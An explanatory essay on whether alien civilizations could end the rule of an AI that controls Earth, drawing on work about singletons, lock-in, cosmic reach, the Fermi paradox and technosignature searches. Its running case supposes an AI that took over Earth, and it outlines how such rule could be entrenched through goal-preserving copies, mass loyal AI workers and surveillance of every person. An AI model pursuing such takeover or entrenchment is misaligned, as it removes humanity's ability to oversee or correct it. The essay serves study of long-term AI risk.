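# Would alien civilizations end the rule of an AI that controls Earth?

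## What permanent rule would mean, and how far it could reach

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence have asked whether an AI that gained control of Earth could keep it permanently. Most of this work considers rivals on Earth, such as rebels, competing states or other AI systems. But an alien civilization, or an AI built by one, might also be spreading through the universe, and controlling Earth would not give Earth's AI any power over it. Any estimate of whether the two would meet, and how the meeting would end, depends on cosmology, how often intelligent life evolves, the resources needed to attack and defend over long distances, and some disputed rules of probabilistic reasoning.

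The running example is an AI that rules Earth, has no rival left there, and starts expanding into space at half the speed of light. A *power* is any civilization or AI, whatever its origin, that controls at least one star system and can act beyond it. The AI is one such power, and the question is what other powers could do to it.

### Singletons and lock-in

A *singleton* is a single decision-maker at the highest level, with no rival able to challenge it within its domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defining it broadly enough to cover a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. His definition requires the ability to prevent external threats as well as internal ones. A world government on Earth would therefore not count if alien civilizations were within reach, but many singletons could exist at once if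 they were too far apart to affect each other. Whether an AI is a singleton in Bostrom's full sense thus depends on whether alien civilizations are within reach, as well as on what the AI does on Earth. Bostrom thought that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", but his reason concerned only internal challengers, which surveillance and mind control could stop from emerging.

*Lock-in* is a state in which some important feature of the future, such as whose values rule, has become very hard to change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) prefer a definition based on uncertainty, in which a feature locks in when many possible long-run outcomes narrow to a few. They avoid "hard to change" because it raises the question of who finds it hard. An AI built to dislike a certain change might be able to make it but never do so. They also allow a lock-in to end, and one of their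 examples lasts a billion years, until Earth's descendants meet aliens.

"Permanent" rule could mean rule for millions, billions or trillions of years. An AI could rule for millions of years without leaving Earth, but it would have to leave to rule for many billions. The ageing Sun will kill complex life on Earth in one to two billion years and probably consume the planet in seven or eight billion. A rule of trillions of years would last as long as the smallest stars burn. Some time after that, usable energy will run out, which will end any remaining rule whether or not there are aliens.

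### Why threats from inside might never end it

Regimes have fallen because foreign armies invaded, because leaders died and their successors wanted something else, because new technology favoured new values, or because soldiers and officials changed sides. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could protect an institution that already dominated the world from all of these threats.

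Their argument starts with the idea that an institution could store its goals as whole minds, which can answer questions about cases nobody foresaw. Any stored data accumulates random errors, but the chance that most copies are corrupted falls exponentially as copies are added, so redundancy can protect the record for millions or even billions of years. If the copies are spread across the planet, and later across several star systems, no local disaster destroys them all.

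Storing the goals does not ensure that anyone keeps acting on them. An AI has to learn to act competently, and learning may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting working systems to a tested state, having copies that have learned little supervise copies that have learned a lot, and running a fresh copy of the original mind to judge hard cases. Many copies with slightly different histories can also vote, which removes random drift. If drift seemed dangerous enough, an institution could forbid certain lines of philosophy or stop developing technology altogether.

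A dominant institution could prevent revolt by manufacturing loyal AI workers until they far outnumbered everyone else. It would then need no cooperation from human soldiers or clerks, and it could assign a watcher to every person if necessary. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, massing a rival force, or leaving to settle unclaimed space.

The paper calls the steps of its argument on memory and dominance solid, and the step on motivation less certain, because nobody can list every possible source of drift. It expresses the most confidence in stability over millions of years on Earth, where a regime could simply stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, it says it is more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years.

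All of this describes what an institution could do if its builders had solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues explicitly exclude the world after an AI takeover, which is the running case here. The steps on memory and numbers still apply well enough. The step on motivation applies only if the AI can make copies and successors that share its goals, and a misaligned AI might not solve a problem that its makers failed to solve. The running case assumes that it does. If it doesn't, its rule may well collapse from within long before aliens could affect it.

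### Why aliens are the exception

The argument about numbers works because the institution got there first and its rivals live in its territory, where it can watch them, outnumber them and keep them unarmed. An alien power would have developed elsewhere, possibly with a very long head start. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites an estimate that 75% of the Milky Way's stars that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun. Finnveden and colleagues make an explicit exception for aliens, who could be as strong as the Earth-born institution or stronger at first contact. They find it difficult to say what would happen if occupied territory can be taken by force, but if it can't, the lock-in could survive contact anyway.

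Some measures that protect the rule at home would make this worse. For example, freezing technology is a good way to prevent drift, but a power that did so early might meet aliens whose weapons were a billion years more advanced.

The danger from aliens also follows a different pattern over time from most other dangers. A natural model of how a long-lived regime ends gives it the same small chance *k* of ending every year. The rule then lasts 1/*k* years on average, and its chance of surviving *t* years is about e^(−*kt*), which falls toward zero however small *k* is. With a yearly risk of one in a billion, the average is a billion years, but the chance of lasting ten billion years is only about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of lasting a hundred billion is negligible.

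The risk from aliens is close to zero until a meeting, and then it may jump. On the models that Finnveden and colleagues cite, that meeting is probably billions of years away. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the AI meets another power after exactly two billion years and that the meeting has a 50% chance of ending its rule. Spreading the same total risk evenly over the two billion years gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 2.9 billion. If that yearly risk continued, the rule would have a 29% chance of ending in the first billion years and essentially no chance of lasting 150 billion. With the risk concentrated at the meeting, the rule has no chance of ending in the first billion years and a 50% chance of lasting 150 billion, provided that no other power turns up later and nothing else ends the rule.

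More generally, if *p* is the chance that the AI ever meets another power and *q* is the chance that such a meeting ends its rule, the probability that it survives this danger is 1 − *pq*. That probability doesn't shrink just because time passes. An AI that expands in all directions may meet several powers, and *q* is then the chance that at least one of those meetings ends its rule. The value of *p* depends first on how far anyone can travel.

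### How far the AI could spread

The space between distant galaxies is stretching, and according to the standard model of cosmology the stretching is speeding up. Cosmologists therefore often use *comoving distance*, which is physical distance divided by the factor by which space has grown relative to today. In comoving distance, distant galaxies stay roughly in place, while a traveller between them slows down over time, taking longer to reach each new galaxy, and can cover only a finite distance even in infinite time.

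In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that nothing leaving Earth now, not even light, could ever reach beyond 16.5 billion light years. He calls everything within that radius the *affectable universe*. It holds about 20 billion galaxies but makes up only about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Telescopes therefore show many galaxies that nothing from Earth will ever reach.

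A craft that maintains a fraction *f* of the speed of light can travel *f* times as far as light. In the running example *f* is one half, so the limit is 8.25 billion light years. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the AI could reach an eighth of the affectable universe, or roughly 2.5 billion galaxies. On Ord's figures, it would reach half of those galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion.

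Keeping up the speed takes effort, because the expansion of space robs a coasting craft of momentum. The AI would have to travel in hops and accelerate again at each stop. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated what happens without the stops: a probe launched at half the speed of light coasts about 4 billion light years, half the distance, and probes launched that way could reach about 116 million galaxies. (Part of the gap between the two counts arises because Ord assumes more galaxies per unit of space.)

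Nobody has built anything that could make such a journey, but Armstrong and Sandberg propose a design that stays within known physics and leaves large margins. In their design, machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, with each batch of collectors powering the next round of mining. Launchers then fire two probes at every reachable galaxy. In the version that travels at half the speed of light, each probe weighs 35 tonnes, almost all of it nuclear fuel for braking on arrival. The payload is a 30-gram machine that carries an AI and can copy itself using material from an asteroid.

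The launch uses about half an hour of the swarm's output; the six hours in the paper's title are for a faster version with fusion engines. A sceptic may doubt that a 30-gram machine is feasible, but even a 500-tonne payload would take only 938 years of output, which is still very short compared with the journey. According to the paper, the assumed efficiency of the fission engine may be the least conservative part of the design. A craft would also have to work after millions or billions of years in space. Even so, the swarm produces so much more energy than the launch needs that it is hard to see energy as the obstacle.

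Other powers could use the same engineering. A power that sets out today could reach Earth only from inside the affectable universe, but two expanding powers can meet halfway. Two that start now and each travel at half the speed of light can meet if their homes are less than 16.5 billion light years apart. A power that started earlier could come from further away.

Such a power may well be an AI itself. Ord notes that journeys on this scale would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood travellers, and the probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's design carry no living crew. The reasons an AI's rule could last on Earth also apply elsewhere. An AI does not age, can copy itself and can keep its goals fixed while biological societies change theirs. Civilizations still expanding after a billion years would disproportionately be ones that had handed control to an AI or lost control to one. This is only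 a tendency, since a biological species could perhaps keep expanding for that long by other means.

### When the groups of galaxies lose touch

Gravity holds the Milky Way together with 54 other galaxies in the Local Group. Space expands between such groups but not within them. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, the gap to the nearest neighbouring group will be too wide for light to cross. Other groups will be cut off at around the same time. Ord calls the period after that the *era of isolation*.

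If a power still holds its group at that point, no one outside can ever disturb it. Finnveden and colleagues draw the same conclusion for a single institution that dominates its cluster. The danger from aliens therefore ends early compared with the lifetime of the stars. A rule that lasts a trillion years would be beyond anyone's reach for about 85% of that time.

Isolation would also break up the AI's domain. Even before it sets in, a craft travelling out at half the speed of light can send a signal home from at most 5.5 billion light years away, so signals from about 70% of the galaxies the AI eventually settles could never reach home. At that scale, its rule would mean rule by copies that share its goals. Finnveden and colleagues think this is compatible with lock-in if there is enough error correction and the copies agree in advance how to settle any differences when they meet again.

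All these limits assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and there is now some doubt about the details. In the standard model, ΛCDM, the dark energy that drives the acceleration has a constant density. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) describes evidence that dark energy is changing, at a significance above three sigma. This evidence combines other data with results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which measures distances across much of the visible universe. It is suggestive, but physicists usually want five sigma before they claim a discovery. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) find compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. In one specific model, they get a 93.8% preference for a future transition that may end in the collapse of the universe. In *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*,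 Turyshev (2026) finds only a mild mismatch with the standard model and shows that small errors in supernova distances could bias the apparent change.

Modest changes would leave the picture roughly intact, since travel has a finite limit as long as the expansion of space keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped but space kept expanding, the limit would disappear. Ord points out that in a large enough universe, an expanding civilization would then eventually meet others on every side, however rare they were. The chance *p* of a meeting would be close to one, and no era of isolation would arrive to protect whoever had held out until then. A collapse of the universe would also rule out lasting isolation, and it would end the AI's rule along with everything else.

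For the AI in the running case, the outcome therefore depends on these questions, in this order:

1. Is any other power within reach, given that astronomers see no sign of one?
2. If there are others, when would the AI meet them, and how much should the fact that humans exist at this early date change the estimate?
3. Can one power take or destroy territory that another already holds?
4. Would the two fight, or would they reach a settlement that both could trust?
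5. Could powers that never meet still coordinate with each other?
6. What would each of these outcomes mean for humans living under the AI?

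## Deciding what the empty sky rules out

Nobody has confirmed a sign of alien technology. Radio searches have found no signal, no alien machine has turned up in the Solar System, and no star or galaxy looks as though aliens are harvesting its energy. This is good news for the AI in the running example, but how good depends on how common we would otherwise expect civilizations to be and whether astronomers would notice them.

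### The Fermi paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply many civilizations. Some should have become visible by travelling, sending signals or rebuilding their surroundings. The *Fermi paradox* is the conflict between that expectation and the fact that we have seen no sign of them.

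In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart compared the galaxy's age with the time it would take to settle it. Ships that travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and never paused between stars would cross it in about 650,000 years. A few years later the physicist Frank Tipler added self-replicating probes, which would build copies of themselves from local material and send them on to the next stars, so one launch could eventually reach the whole galaxy without any crew. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) puts the settlement time at 1 to 100 million years, while the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old. Hart concluded that humanity is alone in the Milky Way, and Tipler concluded that extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist at all.

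One expanding civilization is enough to fill a galaxy, so any explanation of the silence based on what civilizations do has to allow almost no exceptions. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that a mechanism that destroyed 99% of civilizations would do little to resolve the paradox. *The Sustainability Solution* suggests that exponential growth cannot last, which might remove the fastest expanders. But a civilization that took a thousand times as long as Hart's ships would still have had time to fill the galaxy.

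### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Sandberg and colleagues trace the paradox to a mistake in how people combine their guesses. The usual tool is the *Drake equation*, which estimates the number *N* of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors:

*N* = *R*∗ × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

Here *R*∗ is the number of stars that form each year, *f*ₚ is the fraction of stars with planets, and *n*ₑ is the number of habitable planets in each of those systems. Life begins on a fraction *f*ₗ of those planets, intelligence develops on a fraction *f*ᵢ of the planets with life, and a fraction *f*꜀ of the intelligent species become detectable. They stay detectable for *L* years.

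Most people who use the Drake equation enter a single best guess for each factor. Published estimates range from 0.0003 to 100 million civilizations in the galaxy, and 64% are above 100. If the expected number is *N* and civilizations arise independently, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^(−*N*). For *N* = 100 that is 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so anyone who trusted such an estimate should be astonished that we have detected no other civilizations.

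But a best guess hides how wrong it might be. Suppose that a civilization needs three unlikely steps, and that for each step the chance of getting through is equally likely to be 1 in 10 ("easy") or 1 in 10 million ("hard"). The average chance per step is about 1 in 20. Multiplying the three averages by 100 billion stars gives 12.5 million civilizations. Working through the combinations separately gives a very different picture:

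| Number of hard steps | Probability | Expected civilizations | Chance of an empty galaxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/8 | 100 million | almost 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 100 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.0000000001 | almost 100% |

The average over all the rows is still 12.5 million, but nearly all of it comes from the top row, and the galaxy is empty in half the cases.

The effect also appears without such a sharp division between easy and hard. Sandberg and colleagues' own toy example has nine factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to the midpoint, 0.1, gives 100 expected civilizations and practically no chance of an empty galaxy, but drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time.

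For a first estimate with the real factors, they repeatedly drew a value for each factor at random from the guesses in the literature and multiplied the values together. The mean of *N* was 53 million civilizations, but in 30% of cases *N* was below 1, which they treat as the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. In 10% of cases it was below 10⁻¹⁰, low enough for humanity to be alone in the observable universe.

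"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" then replaces the published guesses for the factors in the Drake equation with its own ranges. Most of these span between one and eight orders of magnitude (powers of ten), but the range for the origin of life spans about 200. If life began when a large enough molecule happened to assemble, the waiting time would grow exponentially with the size of the molecule, so moderate uncertainty about the size would produce enormous uncertainty about the rate. The early start of life on Earth does little to narrow the range, because every observer lives on a planet where life did start. With these ranges, the mean number of civilizations is 27 million, yet the chance that we are alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Setting every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic value in the literature lowers those chances only to 41%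 and 32%.

The 38% depends heavily on the width of the range for the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues centre it on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. If the standard deviation were 10, with everything else unchanged, the chance of being alone in the observable universe would be roughly 10%. Nobody knows the right width. Lowering the centre would raise the chance again, and the centre they chose is generous. Finding life that began independently on Mars, for example, would rule out most of the very low rates and bring back something like the original paradox.

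### How much the silence adds

All of these are odds before anyone looks at the sky. The silence then counts against the cases in which civilizations are abundant, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate by how much for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization around 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
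| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No permanent settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Listening for signals barely changes the odds, because telescopes have covered few stars and would pick up transmissions like humanity's ordinary ones only from close by. The galaxy survey changes them more. That result assumes that there is an even chance galaxy-wide civilizations are possible, and that 1% of civilizations become galaxy-wide if they are. The last row, which puts Hart's argument in numbers, changes the odds by far the most. It assumes that settlers would have left something for people to notice.

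Only civilizations close enough to meet the AI matter here. If both sides set out now at half the speed of light, the region where such civilizations could be is only about 4.5% of the observable universe. Because the uncertainty covers so many orders of magnitude, shrinking the volume 22-fold raises the prior chance of finding nobody by only about one percentage point. A bigger gap is that the Drake equation counts civilizations that exist at one time, so it leaves out any that will arise while the AI is still spreading.

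### Searching for waste heat

A civilization in another galaxy may not have reached ours, but astronomers look for such civilizations by their heat, because machines eventually release the energy they use as heat. A *Dyson sphere* is any large collection of equipment that gathers a star's light, such as the swarm built from Mercury in Armstrong and Sandberg's design. It would dim the star's visible light and glow in the infrared. If Dyson spheres surrounded most of a galaxy's stars, the whole galaxy would be unusually bright in the infrared.

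Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, looked for such galaxies among roughly 100,000 observed by the WISE infrared space telescope. None converts more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared light, and only 50 are bright enough in the infrared for the figure to exceed 50%. Dust around newborn stars produces the same glow, so those 50 are weak candidates, and the search could easily have missed a civilization that used a third of its galaxy's starlight.

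Two papers from 2026 lower the limits in different ways. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) assume that aliens could be producing all of a galaxy's mid-infrared light, plus a margin for error. This sets an upper limit on alien waste heat in each of 19,617 nearby galaxies, typically 2% or 3% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. They conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1 in 6,200 nearby galaxies has aliens turning the equivalent of more than a fifth of the Milky Way's starlight into heat at around room temperature.

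Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that Huang and colleagues first removed galaxies whose colours suggest a burst of star formation or an active black hole. A galaxy full of Dyson spheres could have the same colours. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and report that their limit hardly changes when they put those galaxies back. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a method that only sets upper limits could not identify a real case.

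Curtis and colleagues instead fitted a model of each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole to its brightness in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared. Dyson spheres dim a galaxy's starlight and add heat, and the model uses both effects to distinguish them from dust. In 1,419 tests with simulated swarms added to the data, the method could detect swarms that captured 4% to 5% of the starlight in old galaxies with little star formation, but in spiral galaxies they had to capture about 20%. None of the 129 galaxies in the sample showed signs of a swarm. Because the sample is small, it sets a looser limit on how common swarms are. With 95% confidence, fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight.

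At a rate of 1 in 6,200, these limits would still allow about 400,000 occupied galaxies among the roughly 2.5 billion that the AI could reach. The surveys are better evidence against a large, visible territory nearby. A civilization that had spread between galaxies for a billion years would occupy a whole region, so if that region included the nearest galaxies, astronomers should have seen signs of it in many of the galaxies they have already checked.

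*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) describes a search for Dyson spheres among about 5 million Milky Way stars within roughly 1,000 light years. In 2024, the search produced seven candidates with unexplained infrared light, and later work added three more. The paper also cites an estimate that dusty background galaxies are common enough for chance alignments to explain all seven original candidates.

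That kind of explanation has now held up for two of the seven. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed both with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a distant galaxy within about one arcsecond of each star. The older WISE images had blurred star and galaxy together. In one case, the star supplies about 80% of the combined light of star and galaxy at a wavelength of 5.6 micrometres but only about 2% at 15 micrometres. A Dyson sphere's heat would have come from so close to the star that even Webb could not have separated the two. The other candidates now look weaker too, though the Webb observations do not establish what they are.

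Colder machines could escape nearly all of this, because Curtis and colleagues' limits apply to swarms warmer than about 100 kelvin. A power that wanted the most computation from a fixed supply of energy would have reason to run its computers much colder, and *Slysh haloes* (2026) predicts that their waste heat would then appear at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio. Curtis and colleagues cite an earlier search of about three million galaxies for extremely cold waste heat, but it could only detect galaxies that someone had enclosed completely.

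### Powers that might stay silent

None of these searches would detect a power that used very little energy, whatever its temperature. An *expanding civilization* is a power that keeps settling new space until something stops it. The grabby-aliens model, covered in the next section, assumes that such civilizations visibly change the space they hold. A *silent expanding civilization* would spread without making visible changes. It might occupy every star system within millions of light years, leave young planets alone, and intervene only when a local species came close to rivalling it.

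The motive for holding so much territory but using so little of it is unclear. The ruler might keep every outpost small so that none grows into a rival, or it might want to study new civilizations as they develop. It might also be hiding from someone stronger. Or several powers might have agreed on restraint and would jointly punish whoever broke the agreement. Each motive is speculative, but only one has to apply, and only to whoever got here first.

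Silence also seems to require an implausible amount of agreement, since even one faction that surrounded the stars of a few galaxies would be visible. But a silent ruler might control its subjects for billions of years for the same reasons that a singleton on Earth might. An early ruler could also impose silence on civilizations that arose later in its region, whether or not they agreed.

Competition may be a bigger problem. A civilization that visibly harvests whole stars has more energy for expansion and might claim most of the available space before a silent one arrived. The extra energy gives no advantage, however, if a modest amount is enough to send small probes at nearly the highest practical speed.

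It's hard to say what would count against a ruler whose policy is to leave no evidence. A visible power nearby would show that nobody was enforcing silence in this region. Thorough searches of the Solar System could lower the odds that it has a monitoring post here. (Some rules for reasoning from one's own existence push the other way, because silent rulers leave room for more observers like us.)

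In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, independent researcher Ivliev (2026) agrees that expansion would be quiet but concludes that no civilization that began expanding long ago is within reach. Ivliev considers a civilization whose AI-run industry can maintain and extend itself away from its home planet. Such a civilization would need very little energy to spread. Getting a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would gather in hours. At that speed the probe could cross the galaxy's disc in about 10 million years.

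Ivliev compares such probes to insurance. They are worth sending if the chance of a disaster at home, multiplied by the value of what they would save, is greater than their cost. A single civilization that accepts this reasoning could seed a large region. Its probes would be small, lie dormant for long periods and copy themselves only within strict limits. If any old civilization in range had reached this stage, some of its probes should be in or near the Solar System. Nobody has found any, and according to Ivliev, the simplest explanation is that no such civilization arose close enough.

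That inference is weaker than it seems. Ivliev expects to find small, inactive objects in places such as the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits, but concedes that searches for them are underdeveloped. If such objects would probably have escaped notice, the fact that we haven't found any is weak evidence that nobody sent them. The insurance argument also leaves out a risk that would matter to a singleton, since any distant outpost might drift from the singleton's goals and become a rival.

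The two ideas make different predictions. Finding an ancient probe in the Solar System would refute Ivliev's claim that no old expander could reach us, while finding nothing in careful searches would support it. Either result could be consistent with a silent ruler. The two ideas also imply different dangers for the AI, since a probe that Ivliev describes as an archive or an observatory might not be designed to stop anybody.

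Two older proposals are similar. The *zoo hypothesis* is that alien civilizations know about Earth and deliberately leave it alone. The *aestivation hypothesis* is that advanced civilizations are waiting for the far future, when a colder universe will allow more computation for the same energy, though critics dispute the thermodynamics. Even while waiting, a civilization would have a motive to guard the matter and energy it was saving, so an AI that started to consume them might wake it.

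### How an AI could be stopped at launch

If there were a silent alien ruler, the AI would face the danger of a first meeting when it launched its first probes or soon after, instead of a billion years later.

How soon an alien ruler could respond depends on how close its nearest outpost is. Suppose the outpost is ten light years away and the AI needs 31 years to take Mercury apart before it launches its probes, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's design. The first light from the work takes ten years to reach the outpost, and a force that leaves immediately at half the speed of light takes another 20 years to reach the Solar System, so it arrives a year before the launch. From an outpost 50 light years away, the force would arrive after 150 years, more than a century after the probes had left. A ruler that relied on seeing the construction would therefore need a post in or very near every system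 that might produce a rival. On Ivliev's figures, such posts would take few resources.

A ruler with machines already in the Solar System could act even before an AI takes over. No such ruler has stopped nuclear weapons or the handful of spacecraft now leaving the Solar System. If one exists and limits what newcomers may do, humanity has not reached that limit yet.

For a silent ruler with a post close enough to Earth, *p*, the chance of a meeting, is roughly the chance that the ruler exists. If the ruler wanted to end the AI's rule, *q*, the chance that a meeting would end it, would probably be close to one. The ruler might have a head start of a billion years or more, and the AI would hold a single star system, with no copies elsewhere. But the ruler might only want to keep the AI from spreading. The AI could then go on ruling Earth until the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, and the people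 living there might never learn that anything had happened.

The danger would also pass quickly. If the AI's probes had been settling other systems for a few thousand years without interference, an alien ruler that stops newcomers early would be very unlikely to exist. This expansion would give the AI better evidence than any telescope could.

### The possibilities that remain

Sandberg and colleagues' formula for unreliable searches gives rough numbers for this. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before considering the silence, that any civilizations out there would be undetectable. Silence is certain if they would be undetectable, and the settlement calculation gives it a probability of about 45% if they would be detectable. The chance that others would be undetectable therefore rises from 10% to about 20%. The chance of being alone falls from 99.6% to about 90% for the galaxy, and from 85%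 to about 76% for the observable universe.

The most likely case, at about 76%, is therefore that nobody else exists in the observable universe. The AI would then have no one to meet unless a new civilization arose later. The 76% figure depends on the enormous uncertainty about the origin of life. If the range of uncertainty were narrower, more of the probability would go to civilizations in other galaxies.

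About 14% of the probability goes to civilizations that exist, but not in the Milky Way. Some may never leave home, and any that are expanding may be too far away to see yet. For example, a civilization 3 billion light years away that began expanding at half the speed of light 2 billion years ago would already have covered a billion light years. Light from the start of its expansion would not reach us for another billion years, so telescopes would still show the region untouched. If the AI set out now at the same speed, the two would meet in 2 billion years, ignoring the expansion of space.

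The last 10% or so of the probability is that the Milky Way contains other civilizations, nearly all of them undetectable. Only some of those civilizations would stay silent, keep an outpost near the Sun and stop newcomers. If one did, an AI that controls Earth would probably find out within decades of starting work on Mercury.

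## Calculating when two expanding civilizations would meet

If no hidden ruler stops the AI at launch, the next power that could threaten it is an expanding civilization from another galaxy. How soon they meet depends on how far apart they started, how fast each expands, and how much earlier than the AI the civilization set out.

### A worked example

Suppose for now that space is not expanding. Suppose also that a rival's home is 1.5 billion light years from Earth, that the rival started expanding 1 billion years before the AI, and that both expand at half the speed of light. When the AI launches its first probes, the rival already holds everything within 0.5 billion light years of its home, which leaves a gap of 1 billion light years. The two frontiers meet 1 billion years later, after each has advanced 0.5 billion light years. The AI's territory then has a radius of 0.5 billion light years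 and the rival's has a radius of 1 billion, so the rival holds eight times the volume.

The AI would see the rival coming if the rival visibly changes its galaxies. Light from the start of the rival's expansion reaches Earth 0.5 billion years after the AI's launch. The AI's leading probes detect it sooner, about 0.33 billion years after launch, because they are flying toward it. That gives them roughly two thirds of a billion years to prepare.

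More generally, suppose the two homes are a distance *D* apart, the rival has a head start *h*, and the AI and the rival travel at speeds *v*ₐ and *v*ᵣ. The time from the AI's launch to the meeting is

*t* = (*D* − *v*ᵣ*h*) / (*v*ₐ + *v*ᵣ)

Earth first sees the rival at time *D*/*c* − *h*, where *c* is the speed of light. If the AI offered no resistance, the rival would reach Earth at time *D*/*v*ᵣ − *h*. When the AI and the rival expand at the same speed, this is twice the time to the meeting. In the example, the rival could not reach Earth for 2 billion years, which is about as long as complex life could last there.

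The AI can also keep expanding in other directions after the meeting, but the rival never loses its head start. If each side holds whatever it reaches first, the AI ends up with about a third of the distant space around them and the rival with two thirds.

The expansion of space delays the meeting. In comoving distance, which factors out this expansion, a frontier that passes the local galaxies at speed *v* advances by *v*/*a* per year, where *a* is the size of space relative to today. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses this rule to model spreading civilizations. The delay is tiny for near neighbours but large over longer distances. In the example, the meeting moves from 1 billion years to about 1.02 billion. Two powers that start today from homes 12 billion light years apart, each expanding at half the speed of light, would meet after 12 billion years in static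 space but after more than 20 billion in our universe.

By the same rule, civilizations that started expanding early, when space was smaller, would have gained extra comoving distance. One that had been expanding at half the speed of light since 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang would now have a comoving radius of about 7 billion light years, compared with 4.6 billion in static space.

### Hard steps in evolution

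Nobody knows *D*, *h* or *v*ᵣ for any real rival. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) instead simulates many possible arrangements of civilizations to estimate how long one that starts today would probably wait before meeting another. Its grabby-aliens model begins with how long intelligent life takes to evolve.

A *hard step* is a stage in the evolution of advanced life whose expected time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the idea in 1983 to explain why humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning. If intelligence usually evolved in much less than 10 billion years, we should expect to find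 ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about 10 billion years, evolution and the physics of stars would have to share a timescale by chance. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Nearly every planet would then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, and on the rare exceptions it would tend to evolve late.

To see how this affects timing, suppose that a step would take 50 billion years on average and that a planet stays habitable for 5 billion. The chance that the step happens in time is about 1 in 10, and a planet that lasts twice as long has nearly twice the chance. If life needs *n* hard steps in a fixed order, with average times *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the chance of completing all of them within time *t* is about

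*t*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × … × *a*ₙ)

Harder steps make success rarer, but the chance still grows as *t*ⁿ, where *t* is the time available and *n* is the number of hard steps. With six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Multiplying the time by ten multiplies the chance by a million, provided the steps remain hard on that longer timescale. Researchers have used the same mathematics to model cancer since 1953, because a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

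The timing of events on Earth gives a rough estimate of *n*. On planets where all the hard steps succeed, each step takes the same time on average, however difficult it is, and the time left over at the end has the same average length. If one step had used up most of the time, the others would probably not have been completed. Earth's habitable period therefore divides into *n* + 1 stretches of equal expected length.

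Hanson and colleagues estimate that Earth's habitable period lasts 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion of those years remain, which suggests about four hard steps, but life appeared within about the first 0.4 billion, which suggests about twelve. They use six as a cautious middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible. Carter, who had started with one or two, moved to a similar number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). These estimates are weak because they rest on two intervals from one planet's history.

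### Why humans look early

About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last around 2,000 times as long. If their planets stay habitable, the *t*ⁿ rule implies that civilizations are far more likely to arise there than on planets of shorter-lived stars. Nearly all civilizations should then arise in the distant future, yet ours arose only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

Hanson and colleagues calculate how early humans are by combining the rule with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets stay habitable. With six hard steps, humans are among the earliest 11% or so of civilizations even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the earliest 1%.

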